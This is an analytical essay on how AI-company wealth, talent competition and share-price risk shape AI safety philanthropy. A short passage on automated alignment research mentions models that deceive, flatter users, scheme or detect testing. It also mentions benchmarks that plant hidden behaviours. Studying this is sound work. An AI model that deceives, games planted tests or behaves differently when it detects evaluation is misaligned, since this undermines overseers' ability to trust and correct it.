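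Commercial success may still add far more grant money than commercial funding replaces. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes. Only part of that will go to AI safety, but the possible gifts are so large that even a small fraction could exceed what specialist companies raise in a year.

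It also makes donors' money depend on the success of the companies they worry about. As The Next Web points out, the money comes from the same few companies whether it arrives through founders, employees or corporate budgets. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked knowledgeable people how likely the leading labs were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed too. A crash would therefore hurt donors just as investors were leaving, so neither group could easily replace the other's funding. Another person Chen asked thought this might matter less than it seems, because slower progress in AI would make safety funding less urgent.

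### Competing for the same people

Most research spending goes to paying people, so when companies and donors bid for the same researchers, some of the extra money goes into higher pay instead of more work. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that US government spending on research raised the wages of scientists and engineers, even at firms that received none of the money. He estimated that ignoring this effect could make research spending look 30% to 50% more effective than it is.

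A $10 million grant pays for 25 researchers for a year if each costs $400,000, including computing and office space. If competition raises that cost to $520,000, the grant pays for 19, about a quarter fewer, but annual funding totals still show $10 million.

Coefficient Giving's behaviour is some evidence of competition. It encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets, partly so that they can pay more "to compete for top talent". It does not name the rivals or say how much pay has risen. The rivals surely include the frontier labs, whose pay donors would struggle to match even if every AI safety startup closed.

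Carol argues that companies have an advantage because they can offer shares and pay market rates with less scrutiny. Shares matter most to founders. Someone who owns a fifth of a company worth $50 million has $10 million on paper, while the founder of an equally successful nonprofit has a salary but no shares.

A Longview Philanthropy staff member, writing in a personal capacity, argued that nonprofits can pay well, citing the head of the Gates Foundation, who earns $1.7 million a year. US charities have to keep pay reasonable, but what counts as reasonable should rise with the size of the organisation. Matching the shares that companies offer is harder. The staff member also expected grants to become much easier for founders to get, and thought the coming years might be the best time yet to start an ambitious nonprofit.

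Chen complains that donors move more slowly than investors. Investors compete to get into a promising round, while donors often wait for one another to go first. Chen says this has held up money for Manifund's own projects for weeks or months. A founder with a choice may take the investor's money simply because it comes sooner.

Tax, though, favours donating over investing. A donor taxed at 37% can give a nonprofit $1 of earnings but would have only 63 cents of it left to invest after tax, so the nonprofit receives 59% more than a company would. Carol replies that an extra one-in-ten chance of growing to ten times the size is worth far more than that. On average, such a chance makes an organisation 90% larger (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9). This is more than 59%, but not by much, and the growth counts only if it serves the organisation's original purpose.

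Nonprofits have lost founders to companies. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of grant-funded Epoch AI, left with two colleagues to start Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Donors had helped build the expertise behind a company whose goal many of them would regard as part of the problem they were trying to solve. Apollo's staff, by contrast, moved to a company with the same mission.

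The steady movement of newly trained people into the labs is probably more common. MATS, a grant-funded training programme, takes about 100 people a year and admits 4% to 7% of applicants, which implies 1,400 to 2,500 applicants. More than 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, and according to Coefficient Giving they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies.

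A donor could see this as a subsidy to the labs, which would otherwise have had to train some of these people. By the formula, the grant then adds only the training that the labs would not have paid for. But donors may have wanted trainees to join labs, because a lab's own researchers can see models and records that outsiders can't. MATS also has enough applicants to replace most beginners who leave for industry, though an experienced research leader is much harder to replace.

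Donors are now trying to draw people away from AI companies. Coefficient Giving says that many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Halcyon offers up to $500,000 to people who change careers and says it has supported 200 such moves. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 for the same purpose. A grant that covers a year's salary makes it easier to leave a lab, but someone who gives up a large holding of unvested shares may lose more than the grant provides.

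Companies also pay for some nonprofit staff. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows at nonprofits, or about $150,000 per fellow, according to The Next Web. Most nonprofits don't work on AI safety, so few of the fellows will probably work on it.

Donors also compete with one another for staff. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor. The vacancy may be one reason Schmidt Sciences was late in choosing this year's grant winners, although Manifund does not link the two.

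## Whether money is still what alignment work lacks

The vacancy at Schmidt Sciences fits a common complaint in 2026 that AI safety has more money than people able to spend it well. A year earlier, Coefficient Giving was telling other donors that the field was badly short of funds. Which view is right depends on what additional money would pay for and how much of the new wealth from AI companies becomes grants.

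### Why Coefficient Giving wanted other donors

Coefficient Giving estimated in October 2025 that the $9 billion to $15 billion philanthropists gave to reduce climate risks in 2023 was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies an AI total of $450 million to $750 million, far above the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed that year, so the estimate must use a broad definition of the field. Manifund's list for 2026 totals $1.85 billion, including targets, and the climate figure is only five to eight times that. In any case, the amount given to climate is weak evidence of how much AI safety could use.

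In the same appeal, Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to grants that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funder. (A marginal grant is the last one a donor thinks worth making.) Coefficient Giving gave reasons for the claim but didn't show how it reached that range, and it was recruiting donors at the time.

Good Ventures won't fund some good work, and Coefficient Giving gave the example of conservative groups working on AI policy. These groups also gain influence from having recognisably conservative donors, just as groups working on European policy gain influence from having European ones. Coefficient Giving admitted to blind spots too, such as being slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had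 paid for some of that research in the meantime.

Another reason is the matching effect at groups that limit any one donor's share, where a new dollar lets Good Ventures give about one more. The match less than doubles the new dollar's effect, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. Suppose a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good and a dollar at one of these groups does *v* units. The new donor's dollar then produces 2*v* units at the group and gives up 1 unit elsewhere, for a net gain of 2*v* − 1. If *v* is 1, the gain is also 1, and the match has added nothing. For matching alone to explain a gain of 2 to 5, *v* would have to be between 1.5 and 3, meaning that a dollar at these groups does 1.5 to 3 times as much good as one in Good Ventures' marginal grant. That is plausible for a few groups but hard to believe of a whole field.

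The growth in funding in 2026 has most weakened the general claim that alignment work is underfunded. If each doubling of a budget buys about the same progress, going from $168 million to $1 billion cuts the value of an extra dollar to about a sixth of its earlier value. That dollar may still be worth giving, but a donor who relies on the 2024 figures will overestimate its value.

The need for varied donors has probably grown, though. A policy group that takes no more than half its money from Good Ventures can't accept a tripled offer until its other donors triple theirs too. Coefficient Giving also said in September that it would keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, so a small group with a decent idea may still struggle to get funding.

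The source of the other donors' money also matters. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee that company. Such an organisation would have a bigger budget but less independence. It could benefit more from $2 million from a European foundation with no AI shares than from another $10 million from Anthropic's staff.

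### What the AI fortunes might add

The argument that money is abundant begins with a calculation in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff added up three pools of wealth, using the AI companies' valuations in May. The last column shows figures published since.

| Pool | Ransohoff's calculation | Estimate in May 2026 | Later figure |
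|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | $220 billion | $130 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a 13% stake in $900 billion | $90 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | an older estimate, scaled up cautiously | $60 billion | none |

The total is $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed that the owners would want to spend 10% of it a year, or $37 billion, and suggested that annual spending could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so the new money would add at least 6%.

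The lower figure for the OpenAI Foundation comes from *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). It implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, so it may rest on an older valuation. The Associated Press reported the higher figure for the founders, based on Anthropic's offer price in November. If the reported $1.5 trillion valuation uses the same price, as seems likely, that figure implies that the founders own about 9% of the company. Ransohoff's assumption of 13% was too high, but the rise in Anthropic's value more than made up for it. The later figures total about $300 billion, or about $390 billion with Ransohoff's value for the OpenAI Foundation.

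The 10% payout is much less certain. Ransohoff got it by comparing ordinary foundations, which pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year, with donor-advised funds, which pay out 20% to 25%. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor gets the tax deduction on paying in, chooses the recipients later, and faces no yearly minimum. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, debated the estimate with Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving in July, as recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich thinks wealth advisers will encourage newly rich AI staff to leave their money in such accounts, and noted that the wealthy have historically given away only 1% to 1.5% a year. Berger answered that average payouts from donor-advised funds are around 20%. Reich accepted roughly that average but pointed out that nobody publishes the figures for each account, so a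 few accounts with high payouts could raise the average while many pay out nothing.

Reich also gave a reason to expect more giving. People who believe that AI will bring material abundance within 10 or 20 years have a strong motive to donate now, while charity is still needed.

Much of the money will go to causes other than alignment, whatever the payout. Coefficient Giving directs about half of this year's total to global health. Anthropic is also setting up a fund with 5% of its shares, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first 5% is worth $75 billion. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company because it also has commercial value. It suggests using the fund for donations to traditional nonprofits, direct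 payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI disrupts.

### How much the field could use

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much of this wealth would reach AI safety in a strict sense, and how much of that the field could use. Its model starts from $220 million in 2025, the same as the stricter count of that year's grants. It projects that annual funding will rise to $410 million in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, then stay roughly level until 2035. In the model, the field can responsibly spend only $920 million in 2028. Unspent money accumulates to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and from 2033 the field can use the full yearly amount.

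Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. The 2028 jump comes from the assumption that the model's two sources of money, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' shares, both become easy to sell that year. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so part of the jump could come sooner.

The model can be pulled apart further. It has the founders giving $3.68 billion a year to strict AI safety from a pool of $78.3 billion, or 4.7%. The OpenAI Foundation gives $3.17 billion from $221.5 billion, or 1.4%. The Foundation's figure looks generous, since its goal for 2026 is $1 billion across all its programmes. Scaling each source's yearly giving to newer estimates of its wealth produces the following:

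| Change to the model | Money available in 2028 | Multiple of what the field can use |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.84 billion | 7.4 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake is worth $130 billion | $5.5 billion | 6.0 |
| Founders' pledge is worth $112 billion | $8.4 billion | 9.2 |
| OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to strict AI safety | $3.7 billion | 4.0 |
| Both sources lose 80% of their value | $1.4 billion | 1.5 |

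A surplus remains in every row, so share prices don't drive the result. Donors' behaviour matters much more. If the Foundation gives nothing, the surplus vanishes when the founders put less than about 1.2% of the modelled pool into strict AI safety each year. It would also vanish at Reich's historical rates. Chuzeville's $6.84 billion is about 18% of Ransohoff's $37 billion. If the owners of the $370 billion gave away 1% to 1.5% a year instead of 10%, and AI safety still got 18%, it would receive $0.7 billion to $1 billion, close to the field's modelled spending capacity.

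The result also depends on the estimate of how much money the field can use, which grows by an average of 49% a year between 2028 and 2035, from $920 million to $14.86 billion. The field would catch up with the available money in 2036 if this capacity grew by 30% a year, and in 2031 if it doubled every year. Starting with twice the capacity in 2028 would bring the catch-up date forward by less than two years. Donors who want to shrink the backlog therefore have more to gain from training people and founding organisations, which raise the growth rate, than from getting existing groups to spend a little more.

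Hiring might slow growth. At $400,000 for each researcher, including computing and office space, $920 million pays for 2,300 people and $6.84 billion for about 17,000. MATS trains about 100 people a year. Experienced leaders take longer to train than beginners, and 17,000 researchers would need many such leaders.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $920 million in 2026, two years before the whole field could use that much, according to the model. Part of the difference is that Coefficient Giving's total includes security and training, and that some of its grants pay for two or three years of work. Allowing for both, the strict total for this year is probably below the limit, though closer to it than one would expect from a model starting at $220 million.

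Coefficient Giving largely agrees with the pessimists about the shortage of people. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own lack of staff time is its main constraint. It has responded by making larger grants, since a $70 million grant takes far less than a hundred times the work of a $700,000 one. It also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. On that view, a shortage of people is a reason to give early, because donors can pay now for the training, salaries and managers that will let the field use later money.

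Chuzeville's limit also depends on what counts as using money well. Under a hard ceiling, every dollar above $920 million is wasted until the field grows. If returns instead diminish so that each doubling of funding buys the same progress, going from $220 million to $920 million is about two doublings, and going from $920 million to $6.84 billion is nearly three. The money above the ceiling would then buy more progress than the increase up to it. The hard ceiling is probably more accurate in the first year or two, when new groups have nobody to hire, and the doubling rule more accurate later.

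A donor also has to compare AI safety with other uses of the money. In the July debate, Reich suggested that anyone unsure what to fund could give to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. Cash giving has limits to its growth too, because recipients need mobile phones to get the money. GiveDirectly offers them phones for about $15 and has spent part of this year building a supply chain for more, according to the Associated Press. But phones are much easier to get than research leaders. A weak alignment grant therefore has to beat a cash transfer, and many donors who accept that the field matters could reasonably decide that such a grant doesn't.

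### Computing power in place of people

Buying more computing power is the obvious way to spend more without hiring. If each of the 2,300 researchers used $1.6 million of computing a year on top of the $400,000, the field would spend $4.6 billion, two-thirds of the modelled money. Coefficient Giving already encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. Whether the extra spending would achieve much depends on how much of the research AI agents can do.

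AI agents can already do alignment research on some problems. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. They tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

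The word "well-characterized" in the title is important. When a failure has a score, an agent can change the training, measure the result and repeat for as long as someone pays for the chips. Money then leads fairly directly to progress, and the number of people matters less. There is no such score for whether a future model will learn to scheme. The small models in the study also differ greatly from a frontier system that may detect that someone is testing it.

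Models do much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, also from August 2026, asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November on newer models, two scored near chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

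The test has only 92 pairs, and random guessing would quite often score five points above or below 50%, so the below-chance result may be bad luck. Experts are also estimated to disagree on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Still, a year of rapid progress in mathematics and programming has brought no visible improvement on this task, and choosing between proposals is what Coefficient Giving's staff don't have enough time to do. Cheap agents could make that shortage of time worse by producing more results and plans for people to judge.

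Automated research therefore lets the field spend more money, but mainly on problems that people already know how to measure. Labs and startups also have the most reason to pay for work on those problems, since customers notice many of them and a lab can run its own agents on its own chips. Donors probably get more from paying people to turn a vague worry into something an agent can score. *AuditBench* did this for hidden behaviours by planting known ones. With a benchmark like that, a grantee could spend $10 million on agents that look for better auditing tools, but the agents might find tools that are good only at detecting planted behaviours. Someone with judgement would have to check for that, so the work would still need people, though fewer.

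### If AI share prices fall

Moskovitz and Tuna's money came from Facebook, but the next wave of philanthropic funding will come from shares in the labs that grantees examine. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* calls independent scrutiny of frontier AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that funding for it will rise and fall with the price of those shares.

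Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market show how fast that can happen. It sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). After a strong first day, the price fell about 6% in early trading on the 20th (Reuters, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026). By the 24th it was below $83, and the company had lost nearly $500 billion of market value in four trading days (Duprey, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, 2026). On 4 December the shares closed at $91.88, up 11% in a day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

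Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.35 billion. The rise on 4 December added about $12 billion, roughly twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Few founders would change a grant because of one day's trading. Most of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares before the spring, so the price that matters for them isn't known yet.

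A lasting fall in AI shares would affect startups through their investors, who could expect to sell their stakes for less. A startup whose last round paid for 18 months of work could wait out a short slump, but in a long one it would have to raise money when donors with AI shares were poorer too.

A crash would make safety funding less urgent only if it were caused by a slowdown in the technology. Duprey blamed the November fall on rising interest rates on US government debt, Anthropic's two classes of shares and the gap between its value and its profits. None of these makes the next model safer. A price war with cheap open models could also cut the labs' value while spreading AI capabilities more widely. A serious accident is the worst case for funding, since it could make the shares collapse and raise demand for independent investigators in the same week.

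How much damage a fall does depends on when it comes. In Chuzeville's scenario, an 80% drop in 2028 would still leave $1.4 billion, more than the field could use. The same drop in 2033, when the field has grown enough to spend all $6.84 billion, would remove the pay and computing budgets of four-fifths of it. The field had a smaller shock of this kind in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable fund. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading backer of effective altruism. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Relying on several funders who all hold shares in Anthropic and OpenAI would be a less obvious form of the same mistake.

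The backlog could serve as insurance against a slump in AI shares. If donors sold shares as the money piled up and held the proceeds in cash or government bonds, $20 billion would replace the full $6.84 billion a year for almost three years. If they kept the $20 billion in AI shares, an 80% fall would leave $4 billion, enough for about seven months. Money waiting in a donor-advised fund, which Reich regards as a scandal, could therefore be quite useful to alignment researchers, provided the donor sells the shares before the slump and pays out when it comes.
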